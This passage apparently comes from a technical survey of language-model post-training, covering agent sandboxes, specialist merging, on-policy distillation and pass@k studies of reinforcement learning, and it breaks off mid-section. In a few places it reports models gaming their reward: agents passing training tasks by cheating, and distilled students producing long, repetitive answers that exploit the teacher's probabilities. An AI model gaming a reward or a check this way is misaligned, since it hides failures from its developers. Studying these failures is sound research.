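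A sandbox spends most of its lifetime, sometimes about 98%, waiting for the model to write, so Moonshot's software, AgentENV, pauses sandboxes while they wait. Saving a sandbox's state takes 133 milliseconds and resuming it takes 49, and a paused sandbox uses no processor time or memory. If every sandbox worked only 2% of the time, pausing them could in principle let a machine serve 50 times as many. Pausing also lets the trainer set an unfinished rollout aside and continue it after the next update.

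AgentENV can also copy a running sandbox, and the grader runs its tests on the copy so that they don't affect the original. Moonshot gives each agent a virtual machine with its own operating system because agents had caused crashes and deadlocks in lighter containers, which share the host's operating system.

### Keeping or discarding earlier reasoning

An agent that makes 100 tool calls may write reasoning before each one. Keeping all of this reasoning helps the agent remember its plan and which ideas have failed, but it fills the context. DeepSeek-V3.2 kept its reasoning while it worked on a request and discarded it when the user sent a new message. This wasted tokens in long projects because the model had to work out its plan again after every message.

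*DeepSeek-V4* changes the rule for conversations that use tools. The model now keeps all its reasoning, including its reasoning on earlier requests, though it still discards old reasoning in ordinary chats. An agent that makes 20 calls per request and writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each call would accumulate 40,000 tokens of reasoning after four requests. That would fill 31% of a 128,000-token context window but only 4% of DeepSeek-V4's million-token window.

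Whether DeepSeek's software keeps the model's reasoning after a tool call depends on how the agent program returns the result. Some programs, such as Terminus, return tool results as user messages. The software then treats the conversation as an ordinary chat and deletes the reasoning after each result. DeepSeek recommends turning reasoning off in such programs.

Very long tasks can overflow any context window. Once the context exceeds 80,000 tokens, Meituan's model replaces old tool results with a summary. If it reaches the maximum number of turns, it discards everything except the original question and starts again. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, this combination usually beat either method alone, and accuracy rose from 55.8% to 73.1% as the compute budget grew. A larger window reduces the need for summaries. Kimi K3 scored 90.4 on BrowseComp when it kept its full context,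 and 91.2 when it condensed the context after 300,000 tokens.

### Two small training runs

Two smaller projects trained agents without a large developer's budget. Raoof and colleagues trained their main release, OpenThinkerAgent-32B, using only supervised tuning on 100,000 agent traces (records of complete attempts). RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) describes a model that the company improved with reinforcement learning on about 1,200 tasks. Both teams used Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent solves by typing commands.

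| | OpenThinkerAgent-32B | DaisyRose-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
| Training data | 100,000 traces from GLM-4.7 | The model's own attempts at about 1,200 tasks |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.5% to 26.2% (version 2.0) | 5.6% to 12.0% (version 4.1) |
| Software engineering | 29.1% to 54.0% (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.2% to 46.2% (DeepSWE) |

The gains are not comparable because the tests and starting models differ. Qwen3-32B was a weak agent, while Qwen3.8-27B already scored 73.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

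Raoof and colleagues ran more than 100 experiments to choose their data. In most of them, they tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 traces. The source of the tasks mattered most. Among 95 sources, synthetic bug fixes gave the best score on a 100-problem sample of SWE-bench Verified (32.3%), and questions from a computing forum gave the best score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (10.9%). The worst source gave 0% and 0.4%, respectively.

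GPT-5.3-Codex did best of the teacher models on the benchmarks, but training on its traces gave the worst results. Models trained on them scored 21.7% on the SWE-bench sample, compared with 28.0% for those trained on traces from GLM-4.7. One possible reason is that OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning, so the traces may contain actions without the reasoning behind them. Removing traces with fewer than five turns improved results, even when Raoof and colleagues kept the number of training tokens the same.

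Collecting more attempts at the same tasks stopped improving scores somewhere between 31,600 and 100,000 traces. One source had only 997 questions, so Raoof and colleagues used a language model to rewrite them into more than 21,000 versions, and scores rose again. Rewriting had made no reliable difference with 10,000 traces. Varied wording seems to matter only when a model would otherwise see the same prompt many times.

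A separate reinforcement learning run on the smaller model took 46 hours on 24 A100 chips. The table shows averages over the SWE-bench sample and two sets of terminal tasks.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3.6 |
| Supervised tuning only | 15.1 |
| Supervised tuning, then reinforcement learning | 21.7 |

Without example traces, the model almost never succeeded, so reinforcement learning had little to reinforce. Once the model had learned from traces, the choice of tasks was just as important. The 21.7 came from short programming problems with automatic tests. Repeated runs differed by about 2 points, and only this task source and one other, of the eight tested, raised the average by more than that. A team could easily have tried one of the other six and concluded that reinforcement learning doesn't help agents.

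RadixArk put much of its effort into choosing tasks. With Eigent AI, it built thousands of candidate tasks, ran the original model on each one and redesigned the tasks to expose the model's mistakes. It adjusted each task until the model solved it neither too often nor too rarely, and fixed or removed tasks that an agent could pass by cheating. Each task linked several problems, and an attempt could last 1.5 hours and involve more than 100 tool calls.

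The run took 18 days on 144 H200 chips, with 128 generating rollouts and 16 computing the updates. That is about 63,000 GPU-hours, or more than 50 per task. The project used about 944,000 sandboxes, with at most 1,566 running at once. DaisyRose-27B more than doubled its score on Terminal-Bench 4.1, but its scores on six other benchmarks rose by only 0.4 to 4.0 points. RadixArk reports no run on ordinary tasks of the same length, so it is unclear how much the careful selection contributed.

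### Common failures

A model may call a tool that doesn't exist in its current agent program, as gpt-oss did in the leaderboard logs that Mavrin examined. This is likely when the model trained with the same few tools throughout. Varying the tools, as Moonshot did with its thousands of agents, forces the model to use the descriptions in the prompt. Changing the tools' names should help for the same reason that random command names helped in Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiments. The agent program can also return an error that lists the available tools, so the model can correct itself.

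Badly formatted calls become rarer during reinforcement learning because they accomplish nothing. An inference engine can also prevent them by blocking every token that would break the format. The training engine must then apply the same restriction when it computes probabilities, or its results will differ from the inference engine's, as happened with Microsoft's sampling cutoff. Blocking tokens ensures that the software can read the call, but the call may still not make sense.

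Needless tool calls are harder to prevent. To train *Kimi Researcher*, its web research agent, Moonshot AI wrote tasks that were impossible or very inefficient to solve without particular tools. Such tasks teach a model to use tools, but a model trained only on them gets no practice with questions it could answer directly, such as 17 × 24. A penalty for each call discourages waste, but it has to suit the number of calls the task needs. If a correct solution gets a reward of 1 and each call subtracts 0.01, a correct solution that needs 100 calls has a total reward of zero.

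Reinforcement learning on outcomes can reduce needless tool calls without penalizing them. In Raoof and colleagues' best run, the model replaced loops of thinking and searching with a short routine of exploring the code, making a change and submitting it. Meituan also saw fewer unnecessary calls and questions to the user after training on progressively harder tasks.

A model's skill can also depend on the agent program used in its training. Raoof and colleagues tested each model in Terminus-2 and in the program its developers had used, then reported the higher score. This is fair to models trained in other programs, but it hides how much they lose when they switch. For Kimi K3, Moonshot varied the tools, system prompts and memory between groups of tasks, and its training software could reproduce several existing agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report*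 (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) also names generalization across agent programs as a goal of reinforcement learning. A team can measure this dependence by leaving one agent program out of training and comparing the model's scores in that program with its scores in the ones used for training.

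## Combining several trained specialists into one model

Developers want one model that can do mathematics, write code, use tools and hold a conversation. All of these skills depend on the same weights, so training for one can make another worse. R1's programming scores, for example, fell when it was trained with a reward for helpfulness.

The simplest approach is mixed reinforcement learning, in which one model trains on prompts from every domain and each domain keeps its own verifier or reward model. One domain can then dominate the updates. Suppose a batch has equal numbers of 10,000-token math solutions and 500-token chat replies. If the trainer averages the loss over all tokens, math accounts for about 95% of it. The trainer can average within each domain first, but the domains still share one learning rate and one stopping point.

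Many developers now train a separate copy of the model for each domain and combine the copies afterward. Each specialist gets the settings that suit it, and the team can test it before combining it with the others, an advantage noted in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The hard part is keeping every specialist's best results in the combined model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that combines twelve specialists.

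### Averaging the weights

Averaging the specialists' weights takes the least compute of any way to combine them and needs no further training. It can fail because a model's output isn't a simple sum of its weights. For example, a toy model might multiply its input by two weights in turn, where the correct overall factor is 4. One specialist has weights of 1 and 4 and the other has 4 and 1, so both give 4, but the averaged model has 2.5 and 2.5, which gives 6.25. The error would be much smaller if both specialists had stayed near a shared starting point of 2 and 2. With weights of 2.1 and 1.905 in one and the reverse in the other, the averaged model would give about 4.01.

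In practice, specialists usually share a starting point, but merging them still gives mixed results. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) reports that merging the weights of specialists in image and text tasks closed 67% of the gap between the base model and the specialists. If the base model scored 40 and a specialist 70, the merged model would score about 60. The paper cites one study in which an equal-weight merge of text specialists closed less than half of the gap, and another in which merging recovered most of the gains. A merged model can also be trained further, as it was to produce the small text-recognition model in the *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026).

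### Training on the specialists' answers

A team can also have each specialist write answers in its own domain and use all the answers for instruction tuning. The strongest evidence for copying a teacher's answers comes from R1, although R1 was a single strong teacher, not several specialists. In 2025 DeepSeek tuned six smaller open-weight models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the roughly 800,000 examples from R1's second round of tuning. It used no reinforcement learning on these models. For comparison, it trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 updates.

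| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH (500 problems) | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Tuning on R1's examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Tuning the smaller model on R1's examples produced higher scores than reinforcement learning on every test, by 25.6 points on AIME. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce solutions that the smaller model finds, while R1's examples contain methods that a much larger model had already found. The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1. It also doesn't show that the smaller model had reached its limit, since reinforcement learning after the tuning might have raised its scores further.

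This method shares its main weakness with all behavior cloning. *Intern-Med* (2026), which describes a medical reasoning model, objects that the student would train on text written by other models instead of its own. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) links the problem to earlier work on imitation, which showed that errors can grow with the square of the task's length. If a student makes a mistake at 0.1% of steps and can never get back on track, it will on average spend about 5 steps of a 100-step task off track, and about 370 steps of a 1,000-step task.

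### On-policy distillation in DeepSeek-V4

On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by training the student on text it generates itself. The teacher only supplies its probabilities for the next token at each point in that text, including after the student's mistakes.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes the method as a replacement for the mixed reinforcement learning in DeepSeek-V3.2. The procedure has five steps:

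1. For each domain, such as math, coding, agent tasks or instruction following, DeepSeek tunes the base model on high-quality examples and then trains it with GRPO on that domain's prompts and rewards. It also trains separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort.
2. The student, which will become the final model, writes rollouts for prompts from these domains.
3. The relevant specialist processes each rollout and gives a probability to every possible next token at every position.
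4. The trainer compares these probabilities with the student's and updates the student to bring them closer.
5. The student writes new rollouts, and the process repeats.

The student learns from more than ten teachers by minimizing

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

where π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is the i-th specialist and wᵢ is its weight, which usually depends on how important the specialist is. D_KL is the KL divergence. The student comes first in it, which makes this the reverse KL. The version with the teacher first is the forward KL.

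DeepSeek explains that the student learns from the specialist relevant to the task, so a math problem gets its signal from the math teacher. Taken literally, the formula instead compares every rollout with every teacher, which would blend their probabilities. For example, if a math teacher gave two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and an equally weighted coding teacher gave them 0.1 and 0.9, the best student would give each token 0.5.

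DeepSeek says the method largely avoids the losses that often come with weight merging or mixed reinforcement learning, but its description includes no scores comparing the three approaches.

### One position, worked by hand

Suppose that at some position the student gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

- reverse KL: 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.154
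- forward KL: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.116

Many developers use a cheaper method that needs only the probability of the token the student actually sampled. The signal for that token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's:

- first token: ln(0.9/0.7) = +0.25
- second token: ln(0.1/0.3) = −1.10

The trainer uses this signal as the token's advantage, so the first token becomes more likely and the second less likely. The average of the two signals, weighted by how often the student samples each token, is −0.154, which is the negative of the reverse KL. Each token gets its own advantage, unlike in GRPO.

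DeepSeek rejected the method that uses fewer computing resources because it makes the gradient noisy and often makes training unstable. In the example, the update to the first token's raw score is 0.25 × 0.3, or about 0.08, when the student samples that token, and −1.10 × −0.7, or 0.77, when it samples the second. The average update is 0.28 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so the noise in a single sample is larger than the average update. With the teacher's full distribution, the update is always 0.28.

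Storing the teacher's full probability distribution takes a lot of space because DeepSeek's vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek therefore saves the output of the teacher's last layer and recalculates the probabilities from it during training. If that output had 7,000 numbers, this would cut storage by a factor of at least 14. DeepSeek's software leaves the teachers' weights in shared storage until it needs them. It also sorts the rollouts by teacher, so a chip never has to hold more than one teacher's output layer, which turns the saved numbers into probabilities, at a time.

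### Why the direction of the divergence matters

Both divergences are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, but they lead to different models when an exact match isn't possible. Suppose a teacher uses two good methods equally often and makes an error 2% of the time. The table compares two students that fall short of this teacher in different ways.

| | First method | Second method | Error | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
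|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49% | 49% | 2% | | |
| Student A | 96% | 2% | 2% | 0.58 | 1.24 |
| Student B | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Reverse KL favors student A, which almost never uses one of the two methods but rarely makes an error, over student B, which uses both but makes an error 40% of the time. Forward KL favors student B. Reverse KL therefore makes sense when a developer cares more about reliable answers than varied ones.

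Reverse KL is slow to teach a token the student almost never uses. Suppose the teacher is evenly split between two tokens and the student gives the second a probability of 0.001. The reverse KL gradient raises the second token's raw score by 0.007, and the forward KL gradient raises it by 0.499. With the sampled-token method, the student would usually have to reach that position about 1,000 times before it tried the token once. Song and Zheng add that a negative signal doesn't indicate what the student should write instead. It raises the other tokens' scores in proportion to the student's current probabilities, so a token the student rarely uses gains little.

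*Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on an engineering model, uses forward KL instead. To save memory, it keeps the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups the rest into one category.

### Kimi K3 and other recent models

After instruction tuning, Moonshot's *Kimi K3* used reinforcement learning to train nine specialists, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three effort levels (low, high and max). *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* notes that Moonshot built all nine itself. These specialists then served as teachers, and the student learned from the one that matched each prompt's domain and effort level. Two teachers may answer the same coding question very differently, one briefly and one at length, so the effort setting has to determine which one the student imitates.

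Moonshot converts the teacher's probabilities into a reward for each token and limits its size to reduce noise. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which describes a model for command-line work, gives a formula of this kind:

a = clip( log(q/p), −c, c )

Here q is the teacher's probability for the sampled token, p is the student's and c is the limit. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.0001, the unclipped signal is −8.0. With c = 5 the signal becomes −5, which still lowers the token's probability but keeps this one token from dominating the update.

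Developers differ on how much of the teacher's probability distribution to use. *Motif 3* (2026) uses only the sampled token's probability, although its software can handle the whole vocabulary. The OvisOCR3 team compared using sampled tokens with matching several likely tokens at each position, and chose to match several.

| Model | Teachers | What the student matches |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | More than 10 | Whole vocabulary |
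| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | 12 | Whole vocabulary |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 2 | Whole vocabulary |
| *Kimi K3* | 9 | A limited reward for each token |
| *Motif 3* | 7 | Sampled token |
| *IQuest-Q1* | 4 | Sampled token, with a limit |
| *Micius-Flash* | 4 | Teacher's top 32 tokens, forward KL |
| *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* | 5 | Student's own top tokens |

A student trained only to match its teachers is not rewarded for surpassing them. The Solar Open 2 developers accepted this limit because they wanted only to preserve twelve strong specialists. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) instead adds α times an advantage based on the rollout's outcome to each token's signal. With α = 0.1, an outcome advantage of 1.73 would raise a token's signal from 0.25 to 0.42. This rewards the student for correct answers to which the teacher assigns low probability, but brings back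 the risk of reward hacking.

Some teachers can also influence the model at the expense of others, as domains can in mixed reinforcement learning. Micius-Flash averages the loss within each task category before combining the categories. *Open-MOPD* (2026) sets equal target shares for its math, coding and instruction-following teachers, because math and coding responses can reach 16,000 tokens and instruction-following responses only 2,000.

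### Students that repeat themselves

On-policy distillation can fail badly even while its loss falls smoothly. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, used Qwen3-4B to teach the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base. By the end of training, 99.4% of the student's answers to AIME problems hit the limit of about 8,000 tokens, and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher hit the limit in only 2.1% of its answers and had no severe repetition.

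Cui and colleagues consider this a form of reward hacking, with the teacher's probabilities as the reward. Before training, they ranked the student's answers by the average signal from the teacher. The highest-ranked answers were long, repetitive and almost never correct. A teacher that rarely starts a loop may still continue one already in the student's text. If the student has a 10% chance of leaving a loop at each token, the loop lasts about 10 tokens on average. If the teacher's chance is only 1%, training the student to match it lengthens the loop to about 100 tokens.

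Two fixes helped. The first was to exclude from the loss every rollout that reached the length limit. This raised average accuracy on four sets of math problems from 10.2% to 13.2%, although only about 10% of the rollouts remained in the loss. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, the same fix raised accuracy by only 0.5 points. The second was to start with a student that had already gone through instruction tuning. The problem never appeared in that student, which reached 16.4%, partly because it was stronger to begin with.

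The method worked much better when the teacher and student were closely related models. JustRL-1.5B is a version of R1's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with further reinforcement learning. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the original distilled model's AIME accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. The gain came from more reliably solving problems that the student could already solve some of the time. After up to 1,024 attempts per problem and a manual check, Cui and colleagues found no problem that only the trained student could solve. In these experiments, distillation on the student's own text did not add new problem-solving methods, whereas copying R1's solutions may have done so.

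### Why a stronger teacher may teach less

A model related to the student can be a better teacher than a larger model with higher scores. In *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) compared JustRL-1.5B and R1's 7-billion-parameter distilled model as teachers for the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. The student improved a lot with JustRL-1.5B but hardly at all with the larger teacher. Similarly, a 7-billion-parameter student learned more from a 7-billion-parameter teacher trained with reinforcement learning than from a 14-billion-parameter teacher.

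Hong and colleagues break the size of an update into three factors:

‖u‖² = P × A × C

P measures how much the teacher and student disagree, A measures how strongly the student's weights can respond, and C measures how well the updates from different positions agree. If the updates from two positions change a weight by +1.0 and −0.9, they nearly cancel, so C is only 0.003 even though P may be large. If the changes are +1.0 and +0.9, C is 0.997.

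The teachers trained with reinforcement learning also tended to differ most from the student at the starts of sentences and at points where the student chooses its next step. The larger teachers' biggest differences from the student were more often on numbers and technical details. This may be why the smaller teachers did better, since a student can probably change how it organizes its reasoning more easily than it can acquire new knowledge.

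These results support DeepSeek's and Moonshot's use of specialists closely related to the student. A team that wants to use an unrelated teacher can first measure how often the two models' most likely tokens overlap on the student's own text, as *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes. If the overlap is low, training the student on the teacher's answers first may help. Hong and colleagues found that this training alone barely raised accuracy on new problems, but on-policy distillation afterward brought substantial gains.

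### Losses outside the training tasks

A student can nearly match its teachers on tasks similar to its training and still lose ability elsewhere. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, trained math specialists from Qwen3-8B and distilled them back into the original model. With a single teacher, the student reached 97% of the teacher's score on the easier benchmarks that resembled its training. On harder contest problems, it scored 8.6 points below the original model. The specialists had themselves dropped 11.4 points on those problems, and most of that loss carried over to the student.

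A better teacher did not fully solve the problem. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, which was generally stronger than the student on the harder problems, but the student still finished 3.0 points below its starting score on them.

Wang and colleagues also compared distillation from several teachers with mixed reinforcement learning on the same combinations of math data. On the harder problems, the distilled students lost 11.2 points on average, while the models trained with mixed reinforcement learning lost 15.7. This is only modest support for DeepSeek's choice, because the team did not tune the balance between tasks for either method. In a separate experiment with a tiny model and simple arithmetic, mixed reinforcement learning eventually did better, probably because its reward depended on correct answers rather than on imperfect teachers.

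Skills learned from different teachers don't necessarily work together. In one experiment, a student learned coding from one teacher and how to use long documents from another, and improved on every test of the separate skills. On coding questions about long documents, the student stayed at 44%, while its teachers scored 50% and 58%. *Kimi K3*, by contrast, credits training across domains and effort levels with "compositional generalization", the ability to combine skills in this way. Moonshot's model is hundreds of times larger than the student and was trained on far more varied tasks, so both findings can be true.

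Wang and colleagues' most promising repairs widen the training data:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace 10% of the grade-school math with broader problems, using Qwen3-32B as the teacher | Student beat the original model on all five math benchmarks |
| Add coding prompts on which the original model is the teacher | AIME 2025 rose from 60.8% to 67.5%, above the original model's 65.8% |
| Adjust the weights after training, moving them away from the specialist's | AIME 2025 rose from 60.8% to 65.0% |

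The second repair, replay, lowered the grade-school math score by only 0.2 points, but it improved just five of the eight scores outside the training tasks. *Intern-Med* also mixes general data into distillation and adds a short recovery stage afterward. Wang and colleagues used narrow training sets on purpose, so developers with broader data may see smaller losses. They can check by comparing the student with the model it started from on tasks that none of the teachers trained on.

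## Testing whether reinforcement learning added ability

A model can score higher after reinforcement learning because it has learned to solve problems that were beyond it before, or because it now reliably reaches solutions that the starting model already found some of the time. Researchers call the second effect sharpening. An ordinary benchmark score doesn't distinguish these cases, because it measures only how often a single attempt succeeds.

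### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and a benchmark score is the average over its problems.

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 2% of attempts. It scores 2% at k = 1 but 99% at k = 256, because the chance of 256 failures in a row is only 0.6%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves nine of the problems on 80% of attempts and never solves the tenth. It scores 72% at k = 1 and 90% at k = 256. The two models score about the same at k = 114, and the base model scores higher at every larger k.

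The trained model is still more useful for almost any purpose, because a user reads one answer and usually can't pick the correct one out of 256. But it solves no new problems, and it fails on one that the base model could solve.

In practice, p is unknown. Teams sample n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain at least one of them:

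pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct attempts out of 256, pass@64 is 44%. Putting 2/256 into the first formula gives 39%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

The choice of k partly determines what counts as a new ability. A base model that solves a problem once in a million attempts will almost certainly fail it at k = 256, yet its pass@k approaches 100% with enough attempts. If training raises that success rate to 50%, the base model could already solve the problem, but too rarely for anyone to use it.

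### The 2025 result

The best-known test is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025), which compared models on three kinds of task before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

| Task | Starting models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Math | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
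| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, R1's 14-billion-parameter distilled model | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Math with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The trained models did better at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them, typically when k was in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and math questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The models trained by the DAPO team and by Liu and colleagues began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024, but also fell behind as k increased. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

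Yue and colleagues concluded that a model trained with reinforcement learning stays within the limits of its base model. Switching among six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, made little difference. Sampling more randomly from the trained model helped only slightly, so entropy collapse did not fully explain the result. By contrast, a small model tuned on R1's answers beat its base model at every k, which suggests that a teacher can supply methods the student lacked.

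They also argued that the base model could already have written the trained model's solutions, because it assigned those solutions high probability. That evidence is thin, since it comes from 16 responses to each of two AIME problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a more direct example, using 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But GSM8K is easy, so it is a poor test for new abilities.

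### The objection about lucky guesses

Guessing is also more likely to succeed when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. A base model's answers vary more than a trained model's, so it is more likely to reach the right answer by luck.

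Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case for the base model. Coding results are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck, and the starting models overtook the trained ones there too. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the whole pattern, though it may inflate scores on math tests with short answers.

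### Gains hidden by losses

An average can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. If training adds 5 problems to the set a model can solve and removes 10, pass@256 drops, which hides the 5 new ones.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for such hidden gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 7,500 MATH problems and saw the usual crossing.

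| Attempts (k) | MATH-500, base | MATH-500, GRPO | AIME 2025, base | AIME 2025, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 7.4 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 83.8 | 84.6 | 16.0 | 19.1 |
| 8 | 88.2 | 86.6 | 20.9 | 22.6 |
| 16 | 90.8 | 88.3 | 26.4 | 26.3 |
| 64 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 36.9 | 36.2 |
| 256 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 53.3 | 46.7 |

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gap at k = 256 is 16 problems solved against 14.

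They then tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Early in training, the model began to solve some of them, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it could solve before. A few of the new successes could be luck, since a model with a true success rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

A second experiment, by Chen and colleagues, avoids that difficulty by updating the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. The trained model's pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so a group in which every answer is wrong produces no update. They instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and skipped the subtraction, which makes the sampled mistakes less likely and leaves more probability for other answers.

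Their explanation is that most updates go to problems the model can already solve within 256 attempts. A model that succeeds once in eight attempts is practically certain to succeed within 256, so further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still narrows the model's range of answers. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, so stopping early would have kept nearly all of the gain in pass@1.

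### Longer training and harder problems

The main reply to Yue and colleagues in 2025 was ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), whose developers argued that much longer training does widen the range of problems a model can solve. In November 2026, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues offered a way to reconcile the two in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. In their account, ProRL's gains appeared on synthetic and unfamiliar tasks, where the base model did badly and so had little to forget. On ordinary math, the base model can already solve many problems, and forgetting some of them outweighs the gains.

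Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH problems of different difficulty. The table shows pass@128.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems gave the best results of the three, though it scored only about a point above the untrained model on OlympiadBench and below it on Minerva. When the team extended the hard-problem run from 512 steps to 2,048, overall pass@128 fell, but pass@128 on problems the base model had never solved rose steadily. It also rose more than it did with training on all the problems. Luck in sampling would have helped both runs, so at least part of the difference seems to be real learning.

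*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. It proposes that sharpening happens when instruction tuning has already shown the model solutions to the same questions. That can't be the full explanation, because Yue and colleagues' math models sharpened without instruction tuning. The result also doesn't rule out the starting checkpoint overtaking the trained model at a k above 32.

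### How good answers become rarer

Another November 2026 paper shows mathematically that a model's best answers can become rarer while its average reward rises. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, call this coverage collapse. Suppose a model gives a perfect answer, worth 1, 17% of the time, a decent one worth 0.9 73% of the time, and a useless one worth 0 the remaining 10%. The average reward is 0.827. A policy gradient step changes each answer's raw score by its probability times its advantage:

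- perfect answer: 0.17 × 0.173 = +0.029
- decent answer: 0.73 × 0.073 = +0.053
- useless answer: 0.10 × −0.827 = −0.083

The decent answer gains most because the model gives it so often. After a step of size 1, the average reward rises to 0.837, but the perfect answer's share falls from 17.0% to 16.9%. The perfect answer eventually recovers in this small example. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the perfect answer first becomes exponentially rare, so training stalls for an exponentially long time, even though the base model needed at most six attempts on average to produce it.

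A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent this. The penalty has to be weak enough to let the policy improve, and by the time it has a strong effect, the problem has already occurred. Huang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of training, repeatedly resetting the reference model to the latest policy avoids the problem, because a strong penalty can then keep each stage short and safe. Their proof gives a reason for a practice that developers had already adopted in ProRL and DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

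The proof applies less directly to math with rewards of 1 and 0, because the average reward on a single problem is then its success rate, and the two can't move in opposite directions. Losses on such tasks more likely come from noise in small samples, or from updates on one problem that change the answers to another. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the most fragile problems are those the base model rarely solves. Most of their rollout groups are silent, so GRPO does nothing to preserve the rare solution while updates on other problems change the model. The paper proposes keeping the policy close to the base model on those problems.

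A team can also train for pass@k itself. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, show that, with a KL penalty, this is equivalent to ordinary training in which each problem's reward is multiplied by

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

where p is the success rate the model would reach at the optimum. For k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 when p is 10% and 0.004 when p is 90%, so nearly all the pressure goes to hard problems. On AIME 2026, models trained this way usually gave up some of the gain at one attempt but did better when allowed many. The contest took place after the release of both starting models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT and Qwen3-4B-Base, so neither could have memorized it. Matrenok and colleagues caution that a better score at large k still doesn't prove that a model has found a new way to reason.

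### Random rewards that raised scores

In *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025), Shao, Li and colleagues replaced the verifier's score with increasingly useless signals. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

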